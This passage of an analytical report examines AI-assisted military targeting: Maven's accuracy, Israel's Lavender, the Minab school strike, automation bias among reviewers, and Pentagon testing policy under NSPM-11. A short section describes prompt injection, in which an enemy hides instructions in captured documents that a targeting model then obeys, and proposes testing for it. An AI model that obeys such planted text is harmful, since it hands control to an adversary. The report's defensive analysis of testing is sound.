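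The corps had been testing the software since 2020 in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early trial in which the program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, prompted soldiers to confirm it, then sent a message to a rocket launcher. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the target in the first exercise as an inflatable tank standing in the open. Either target would be much easier to find than a tank whose crew was trying to hide it.

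The 60% figure also combines two kinds of error. If Maven overlooks a tank, the army misses an opportunity, but if it labels a bus as a tank, people on the bus may die. The figure describes the software alone rather than an analyst using it.

The corps did test people and software together. Its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, told a 2024 conference that every 90 days staff stood over the analysts while the software labelled objects, then considered whether to change the algorithms, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The corps called these checks "1,000 decisions an hour". At that pace, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision. Regular trials with real users are in line with the Pentagon's testing manual for AI, but the corps doesn't seem to have published the results.

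None of these figures measures how well Claude ranks targets, and they have little bearing on strikes against buildings already in the database.

### Lavender

The most widely cited account of hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it used machine learning to rate how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group, and that it had flagged as many as 37,000 people. When officers checked a sample, they found the system was wrong about 10% of the time. Some of those interviewed said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male.

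If those numbers are right, around 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Confirming that a target is male is quick but would catch very few of the errors, because most men in Gaza do not belong to an armed group.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

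The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 public talk, reported by the Guardian, in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups. The talk supports the claim that such a tool existed. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) also write that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. But the three numbers come only from the unnamed officers. The Guardian published their account at the same time as +972 but relied on the same interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the numbers. The 20-second figure may apply only to some officers in some weeks.

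Lavender's 10% error rate is not comparable with Maven's 60% accuracy, because recognising a tank in a photograph is a different task from judging whether a man is a fighter. An analyst can check for the tank by looking at the photograph again. To check a Lavender identification, an officer would have to go through the phone records and other intelligence behind it, which takes far longer than 20 seconds.

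### Targets generated and targets struck

American officials have confirmed that they used AI in Iran but have given few details. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped his forces sift through data in seconds, as Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reported. He also said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

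The numbers in circulation count different things. The fullest account of how Central Command chose its targets is a Bloomberg investigation, published as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, while other writers describe what the software generated or could process:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
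|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | Los Angeles Times, CSIS |
| Hundreds in the first 24 hours | Strike coordinates that Maven generated | Military Times |
| Roughly 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets that Maven generated and prioritised | Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Strikes | Pentagon data, cited by Kane and Chaudhry |
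| 5,000 a day | Targets that staff can process with Maven and Claude | An intelligence official, cited by Steckler |

The second and third rows conflict. If Maven generated only hundreds of coordinates on the first day, many of the targets American forces struck must have come from elsewhere, most likely from lists analysts had compiled before the war. If it generated all 1,000, the software had a much bigger part in choosing them. Even then, "generated" might mean only that Maven moved an existing record up the list.

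An official from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that staff used to process fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The last figure is an estimate of capacity, and American forces struck far fewer targets. They carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, which is roughly a third of the first day's pace. Some of those strikes may have hit the same target twice.

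Comparisons with earlier wars vary too. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, whereas Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The second comparison is more useful because it is between two actual campaigns. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes in Iran. It links this claim to a Reuters article from 20 March, when the war was three weeks old, so at least the total probably came from another source.

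American planners wanted fast strikes to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, since a missile launcher that survives the first day can fire on the second. Steckler doubts that speed achieved much beyond that. He writes that the bombardment struggled to produce favourable results, and compares the number of targets hit with the number of sorties flown over Vietnam, a famously poor measure of success.

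### How long a reviewer has

GZERO Media (2026) reported that Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says the process moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. If N targets arrive each day and R people are on duty at any moment, each working on a different target, the time available for each target is:

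86,400 × R/N seconds

One reviewer working 24 hours a day would have 86 seconds to check each of 1,000 daily targets. Twenty reviewers working the same hours would have about 29 minutes per target, or just under six minutes if there were 5,000 targets a day.

| Reviewers on duty at once | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
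| 100 | 2.4 hours | 29 minutes |
| 2,000 | 48 hours | 9.6 hours |

Twenty-nine minutes is enough for an analyst to compare new satellite images with old ones and search the internet for the address. But that figure assumes 20 people are always on duty, which takes a staff of 60 working eight-hour shifts. With a total staff of 20, each target gets less than ten minutes at 1,000 targets a day and less than two at 5,000. If an analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer from that staff must each review every target separately, each has about three minutes per target at the lower rate and 38 seconds at the higher one.

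So the same 1,000 targets could get a serious review or almost none, depending on how many people review them. Central Command hasn't published the number of reviewers. The figure of 20 comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises and may be far from the number who worked on Iran.

The drop in staff time per target since 2003 partly exaggerates the loss of analysis. With 2,000 staff and 1,000 targets a day, each target would have received 48 hours of staff time, about 100 times as much as with 20 people. But if Cukor is right that only 3% of that time went on analysis, each target would have received about 86 minutes of it, three times the total staff time available with 20 people. His percentages were probably a figure of speech, but his point is fair, since much of the work Maven removed was clerical.

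The calculation also assumes that all review takes place on the day of the strike. Analysts had years to examine fixed sites such as naval bases, so a first day with 1,000 strikes need not have been rushed if they had kept their records up to date, which they had not done for Minab.

### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed.

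The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been inside the base. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images found that a wall separated the two by 2016. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that analysts reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry. The New York Times found that targeting officials had used images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Commercial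 images of the same age did show it, so the officials may have had older or poorer images than the reports suggest, or may not have looked closely.

In March, former military officials told Albergotti that they blamed human analysts rather than AI, because the analysts had failed to recognise changes in the images and had missed public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information, and that a simple internet search could have prevented it.

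The later account in the Los Angeles Times complicates this. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described a series of smaller failures. The outdated record went into Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists, partly because they had to assess how each target served the operation's objectives. With Maven, they did much of this work in minutes. Some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why those personnel expected this.

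Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was responsible for the data. They also said that users of such tools often come to expect something different from what the contract says.

Nothing published so far shows that Maven malfunctioned. It apparently processed the record correctly, so checking its output against the database would have revealed no error. The commander intended to destroy Iran's naval forces, and the database entry served as the specification for that intent. The failure was in validation, because nobody checked whether the entry still described a naval facility.

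Maven's ranking still helped put a site with a faulty database record on the list for the day when staff had the least time to check it. Faster list-making removed hours in which somebody might have asked about the building, and the staff's misplaced trust meant that the record may have gone unchecked by both staff and software. But a slower staff working from the same database could easily have approved the same strike. American forces had misidentified a target before, in August 2021, when a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians.

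After Kabul, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent harm to civilians. Hegseth cut their staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials didn't know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, but someone whose job was to look for civilians would at least have examined the site.

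The United States also had less need for speed than it had with Patriot in 1991, because this time it chose when to attack. Although the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets, planners could have struck the sites with the oldest records later in the week. They would have lost some surprise, but a site that had not been a military facility for years was no threat on the first day.

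More automation might have helped. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the tools had already caught some anomalies. A simpler program could sort 1,000 targets by the age of their latest image and send those with the oldest images to analysts. If 5% of the targets had images more than five years old, 20 analysts could divide those 50 among themselves, spend several hours on each, and finish within a day.

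This account is provisional. The Pentagon had not published its report by 23 October and does not appear to have done so since, although the officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* covered a CNN report of an earlier delay in July. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The officials spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, and some may have wanted to shift blame to the software or Hegseth's cuts.

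The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

### Why people defer to the machine

Psychologists have measured the kind of misplaced trust that the officials described. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students carry out a simulated flight task. Half had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. It was usually right, but the researchers told the students that it could fail and the instruments were always accurate.

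On six occasions the computer did not flag an event that needed a response. Students who had its help responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who watched the instruments without it. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

The first result resembles the Minab case, where staff apparently took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that nothing was wrong. The second gives a rough idea of how much human review helps. If officers caught only 35% of bad recommendations, as these students did, review would reduce wrongful strikes by about a third. But the students were amateurs with nothing at stake, and professional targeting officers may do better. The experiment also didn't compare long deadlines with short ones, so it can't show how much worse people do when hurried.

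People's knowledge of AI seems to affect how much they trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons policy, and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or a machine. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short course on Maven could make some users worse, and it supports the long training on difficult cases that Hawley recommended after the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

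Recognizing aircraft is similar to an analyst's work checking Maven's labels, but the participants were ordinary adults taking a survey. A trial with Central Command's own staff would be far more informative. Testers could slip known errors, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, into a practice list of targets and count how many the staff caught at 29 minutes per target, at six, and at one. That would measure the effect of time pressure directly and show how many reviewers a given pace requires.

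### The September hearing and the Pentagon's position

In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth asking whether Maven had identified the school in Minab as a target and whether a person had verified it. On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

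The five witnesses listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Defense Department. The closest thing to a reply from the department is what Hegseth had already told senators in the spring, that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (quoted in Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, 2026).

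Hegseth is probably right that a person approves the strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, and no published evidence contradicts him. But the witnesses objected that a person can approve a target without having the time or information to check it, and Hegseth's answer doesn't address that. The law doesn't resolve this objection either. Lyngaas reports that it makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

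The department could answer the witnesses without revealing any targets by telling Congress how many people reviewed Maven's recommendations on 28 February, how long they spent on each, and what share they rejected. A very low rejection rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that reviewers approved nearly everything regardless of quality. A trial with errors planted among the recommendations would help determine which explanation was right.

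## Whether testing has caught up with fielding, June to December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure it works. In NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI in national security, he told them to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". He also required every AI system they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

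Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. That seems right about the emphasis, but the memorandum contains more on assurance than the January 2026 strategy, in which Hegseth treated testing mainly as an obstacle.

### What NSPM-11 requires, and from whom

The memorandum defines its four standards. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions, so a supplier could not demonstrate it by testing only the circumstances it expects. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. Steerability, the closest of the four to alignment, is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour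 so that it pursues given objectives.

Nobody can yet guarantee that last property in a frontier model. The memorandum doesn't specify how close a model must come, so the officials who write the tests will have to decide.

The White House assigned the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. They had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them. It is unclear whether they did. Two White House officials were to review the methods before any publication, so the methods may exist but be unpublished.

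A joint strategy on AI risk and assurance was due on the same day. Its stated aim is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of critical AI systems. These are computer security terms for whether an enemy can read, alter or shut down a system, and a model safe from all three could still mistake a school for a barracks.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to lead assurance and directs no money to it. They are mostly right. The memorandum names the people who must write the test methods, but nobody who must run the tests. A proposed AI test range and research into reliability both depend on funding from Congress. The same condition applies to the whole memorandum, so Trump provided no new money for faster fielding either. But the department already had contracts for frontier models, whereas somebody would still have to build the test range.

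Kane and Chaudhry also write that NSPM-11 requires agencies to deploy new models within a month. The published text contains no such deadline, and they may have been thinking of the 30-day rule in the January strategy.

Contracts may give the assurance requirements more force than the memorandum does alone. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the government to turn the requirements into contract terms. The memorandum also directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as a response to Anthropic's usage limits, and they worry that it rewards suppliers for imposing fewer constraints when the department can't check what any of them deliver. But the memorandum's policies also cover reliability, so an agency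 could in principle drop a supplier whose models kept failing, provided it had its own test results to show the failures.

### What GAO found in October

GAO's audit of 14 October 2026 is the best public measure of how much of this work the Pentagon had done. In 2022 the department drew up 64 lines of effort, or planned pieces of work, to put its responsible-AI tenets into practice. By April 2026, 29 of them were still incomplete, according to Military Times.

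As of February, the division responsible for helping the rest of the department had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Officials from the Chief Digital and AI Office told GAO that the division's job was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and to ease policy barriers. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. The armed services and agencies do most of the testing of their own systems, but the division was supposed to supply the guidance and tools for it. Kane and Chaudhry write that the division began building clearer testing processes in the spring, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

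The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies were meant to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they were busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during this gap the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn how others were governing their AI while it set up its own system. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

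In August 2025 the department moved the AI office under the under secretary for research and engineering, and some analysts feared this would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's acting leaders, said the change offered "a great opportunity for us to move much more quickly" (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). But the office also told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacant posts while it restructured. By October there was a Super Intelligence Office, apparently the same office renamed, whose stated job was to get tools to troops "at speed and scale" (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026).

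Press accounts differ on whom GAO surveyed. KJZZ describes ten officials, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes ten parts of the department. Both can be right if one official answered for each part. GAO says it examined uses of AI from selected components, and Bot Mutiny lists them: the five military services, three agencies that handle intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and the commands for special operations and cyber warfare. Each reported on one project, such as automatic target recognition.

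Nine of the ten respondents said they had set up bodies to oversee AI or taken steps towards doing so. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations. This is partly good news, because a team has to look for risks to find them. The answers don't show whether the other four projects were safe, early in development or poorly examined. Four respondents said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

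Some of the obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps said it could not use the responsible-AI tools on classified networks, where many of the riskiest systems run. The Air Force said it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind its suppliers' proprietary models.

GAO's ten projects cannot represent all 378, and GAO did not claim that they could. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The audit also measured preparation for testing rather than its results. Tests can be poor even when the office running them is well staffed, and a service can test a weapon thoroughly without the division's help.

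The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but according to KJZZ it had carried out neither by 22 October. GAO argued that both would help the department adopt AI faster. In Military Times, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University argued similarly that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This is true of a targeting model that keeps misidentifying tanks, but less obviously true of a safeguard that protects only civilians, since a weapon can be effective without it.

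### The missed demonstrations and the missing test bodies

Fielding was behind schedule too. Under the January strategy, each pace-setting project had to produce a first demonstration within six months, by July. On 18 August Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Nobody else seems to have reported this, and there is some doubt about it, since a project could have given a demonstration on a classified network without announcing it.

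If Kane and Chaudhry are right, the delay weakens the idea that testing was what held military AI back. The Barrier Removal Board could already waive many of the department's own testing rules, but they blame shortages that waivers can't fix. Engineers wait most of a year for a security clearance. Pentagon computing centres take six to 18 months to accredit, and classified ones can take more than two years. Contracts often leave the department without the right to train AI on data from its own operations.

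Congress had tried to supply some of the missing capacity. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 authorised a testing sandbox (a separate computing environment where staff can try out AI safely), an evaluation team drawn from several offices, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for overseeing AI. They say the department had established none of the three by August, although all the deadlines had passed. This claim also comes only from their essay, but it fits the pattern GAO described.

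Three Democratic senators wrote in a letter of 21 September that recent events had given them "growing concern" that agencies were putting faster adoption ahead of effective governance. GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on who is responsible for its AI work and who its AI staff are.

### Why a security approval can be hurried

Before a program can run on a military network, officials must grant it an authority to operate. They check whether it would let an intruder in, leak data or otherwise endanger the network. Kane and Chaudhry report that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. If a developer releases a model every 120 days, it will have released three or four newer ones by the time the first is approved.

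They want the department to grant provisional approvals by default and then monitor the software continuously. Reviewers would lose little, because the software keeps changing and a review of one fixed version is soon out of date. Reviewers would also gain from reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts another's approval. Congress has written reciprocity into law, but no department official surveyed in mid-2026 reported an authorisation in under six months, and "reciprocity" often still meant repeating the whole review. *Outpaced*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes making reciprocity automatic for classes of system that meet standard security controls.

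A capability test shows whether the model does the job, under what conditions, and how it fails. The security review doesn't cover this. If a model that recommends targets passes its security review in three weeks, the reviewers have established that it won't endanger the network, but they may never have tested it on a photograph of a tank. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that such a model "has no business in a targeting cell" until someone has compared its accuracy with that of human analysts.

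Speeding up the security review will increase the pressure to skip the capability test. If the review takes a year and a 90-day capability test runs alongside it, skipping the test saves no time. If the review takes 30 days, the same test delays deployment by 60 days, and an official with a monthly target for deployment speed will have a reason to skip it. So the department would need to protect the capability test while shortening the security review.

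Security testing and capability testing overlap somewhat. In a prompt injection, an enemy hides an instruction in material that a model will read, such as a captured document, and the model obeys it. Checking the network for weaknesses may not reveal this kind of attack, because the fault is in how the model responds to text. Kane and Chaudhry sensibly include prompt injection among the capability tests.

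Treating the capability test as a requirement that can never be relaxed goes too far. A model that drafts routine letters doesn't need the same trial as one that recommends targets. But someone other than the supplier should decide how much testing each use needs.

### Reusing old results

Testers can reuse earlier grades when a model is updated. Suppose they have graded the old model's answers to 3,000 military questions. They can put the same questions to the new model and grade only the answers that changed. If 100 changed and each takes five minutes to grade, they need about eight hours, instead of 250 to grade all 3,000.

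The comparison also limits how bad the new model can be. It can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where the old one was right, so:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of new mistakes

If the new model makes no mistakes on the questions the old one got right, the rule for trials without a failure puts the rate of new mistakes below about 0.1%. The new model's error rate should then be at most about 2.1%. Without the old results, testers would have to grade all 3,000 answers again to learn as much.

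Like any fixed set of questions, this one tests only the topics it includes. A set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who has seen the questions, or has tuned several versions on the results, may raise the score without improving the model. And comparing answers can't show how officers will behave with a model that writes more persuasively than the last one.

### Testing every update

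A developer can make such checks part of each software update. When an engineer submits a change, a computer runs the full set of tests and blocks the update if the score falls below a limit. An update that passes goes to a few users before everyone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for making this kind of continuous measurement a regular part of defence testing, against performance standards set by the officials who buy the systems.

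How well this works depends on the number of updates. Suppose one update in 20 introduces a serious new fault and the tests catch 90% of those faults. Then one update in 200 is fielded with a serious new fault. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 1.5% with three updates and about 23% with weekly updates. Weekly updates therefore need much better tests, but they also let engineers correct faults sooner, as Ukrainian developers did with Delta.

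In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the Pentagon's first AI chief argued that testing can no longer be "one and done", and wondered whether specially qualified people could test updates within a unit in wartime instead of sending them to a central facility. A unit's members know their conditions better than staff at a distant laboratory do, but they also want the update, and the tester's commander may want it most. A unit-level tester would therefore need some protection like the independence Congress gave the operational test office in 1983.

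Automated tests mostly verify that a system stays within its specified limits, so they can't show that the limits themselves are wrong. CNAS (2025) recommends placing operators with developers early in a programme, when changing the design is still cheap. A lieutenant who has fought near radars might ask about a second radar outside the search box before anyone has written the code. But an operator who spends a year helping to build a system may become attached to it, so the final trial should use other people.

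### Approvals that expire

Officials can approve a system for a narrow use and a short period, rather than fully approving or rejecting it. They specify the conditions it may work in, limit how much staff may use it, and require new evidence before renewing the approval.

Suppose a decision-support system has completed 300 trials without a failure, so its failure rate is probably below 1%. If a headquarters starts using it 1,000 times a day, it could fail 300 times in the first 30 days and still be consistent with that record. If the approval allows ten uses a day for 30 days, the equivalent figure is three. When all 300 of those uses turn out well, the clean record doubles to 600, the upper bound falls to 0.5%, and officials can allow 20 uses a day with no increase in the number of failures they might expect. They can go on doubling as long as nothing fails:

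| Month | Clean record at the start | Upper bound on the failure rate | Uses allowed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 2 | 600 | 0.5% | 20 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 0.13% | 80 |
| 7 | 19,200 | 0.016% | 640 |

The system would be useful from the first month and would pass 1,000 uses a day in the eighth. This is a good answer to the complaint that testing keeps help from troops who need it.

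The schedule depends on somebody finding out whether each use went well. It is easy to see that a drone missed, but hard to establish whether a system was right to recommend a building as a target. The schedule also depends on the model staying the same. If the supplier replaces it in month four, the record of 2,400 applies only to the old version, and officials would have to restart or show by a comparison like the one above that the new version is no worse. The early months may also be unrepresentative. If the enemy starts jamming in month five, most of the clean record will come from before the jamming.

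Expiry dates are also easy to ignore. By the time an approval runs out, staff depend on the tool, and an official who withdraws it has to explain why. NSPM-11 limits its contract exceptions to a year and requires agency heads to report each one to the White House in writing. A similar rule for fielded AI would at least require someone to decide on each renewal.

### Watching systems in service

An approval that expires is useful only if it is backed by good records. The minimum is a log of what the system recommended, what the staff did and what happened afterwards, with independent analysts checking a random sample. The sample needs to be random because staff will report only the errors they notice.

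The share of recommendations that analysts check determines how long a fault goes unnoticed. If a system makes 100 recommendations a day and one of them is wrong each day, analysts who check one in 20 will find the first error after 20 days on average, when the system has made about 20 errors. If they check one in five, they will find it after about five days. That delay is tolerable for supply forecasts, but with airstrikes it means people are killed before anyone learns of the fault. Monitoring after fielding can therefore supplement a trial beforehand but can't replace it.

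Analysts could still use monitoring to answer some questions that the Pentagon has left open. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran war were correct. If Central Command kept the images and labels, analysts could check a random sample of 1,000 and estimate Maven's accuracy to within about three percentage points. At five minutes each, the checks would take one analyst about two weeks. Some labels would be impossible to verify from an image, but the estimate would still be far better than the public figure from 2024.

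Three respondents didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems, which is more worrying than most of GAO's numbers. Patriot's clock fault was discovered in 1991 only because Israeli units had recorded their data.

### Who should run the tests

The Pentagon relies heavily on test results from the companies that sell it AI, an approach Kane and Chaudhry call "rent-a-bench". They want Congress to pay for independent test centres in universities and federally funded research centres. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations, could lead the work.

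The centres would compare a model's target recognition with that of human analysts on classified data. They would try to make it invent facts or obey planted instructions, and would repeat the tests on each new version. They would also have officers use it at the pace of a real operation and measure how closely they checked its output. This last test is the most valuable, because a supplier's benchmark or a question set can't measure that checking, and the Iran war has shown how important it is.

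Independent centres would have few agreed methods to apply. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published only draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models. New staff would need clearances. The 2026 defence act directed the department to set up an AI institute at a university, but for training and basic research rather than regular testing. Outside centres can also lose their funding, as the test office's contractors did in 2025. Kane and Chaudhry propose that Congress fund the centres and require reports on their results, which would reduce that risk.

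For the near term, Kane and Chaudhry propose making evaluation, staff, computing and data a separate pace-setting project under one leader from the Responsible AI office. That leader would have access to the Barrier Removal Board, and the under secretary would review the project's figures every month. This is clever because it would make officials answer for slow testing as they already do for slow fielding. The monthly figures would cover engineers hired, computing delivered and data rights secured. None of these figures shows whether a model in service has been tested, so the project should also report the share of each model's time in use that comes after its evaluation is finished. The two years Kane and Chaudhry allow for results is also a long time, enough for six models at one every 120 days.

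### Letting combat decide

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He also announced a study called Project Meridian, led by Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, according to an Intercept report summarised by Bot Mutiny. Luckey founded Anduril, which sells the kinds of weapon the command would use. Former defence officials told The Intercept that the plans invited waste, fraud and abuse.

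A command that uses autonomous weapons could also help choose them based on how well they perform in combat. This approach has considerable merit because operational testing tries to imitate combat. The Altius went through a company's tests and then failed when Ukrainian soldiers used it at the front.

But commanders don't hand out missions at random, so a raw score can mislead a buyer. Suppose two drones each fly 100 missions:

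| | Hits in clear conditions | Hits under jamming | Total hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74 of 100 |
| Drone B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50 of 100 |

Drone B is better in clear conditions and twice as good under jamming, yet its total is much worse because its users sent it on the harder missions. A buyer who looked only at totals would choose A. A unit that wanted to keep its favourite drone could also protect the drone's score by flying it only in clear conditions.

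Hits are also easier to count than mistakes, though even hits can be miscounted, as the dispute over Patriot's record in the Gulf War showed. A command may record a drone strike on the wrong truck as a hit unless someone investigates, and it would have little reason to investigate a weapon it liked. To make combat results useful, the department would need to record the conditions of every mission, including failed ones, and let people outside the command check the outcomes.
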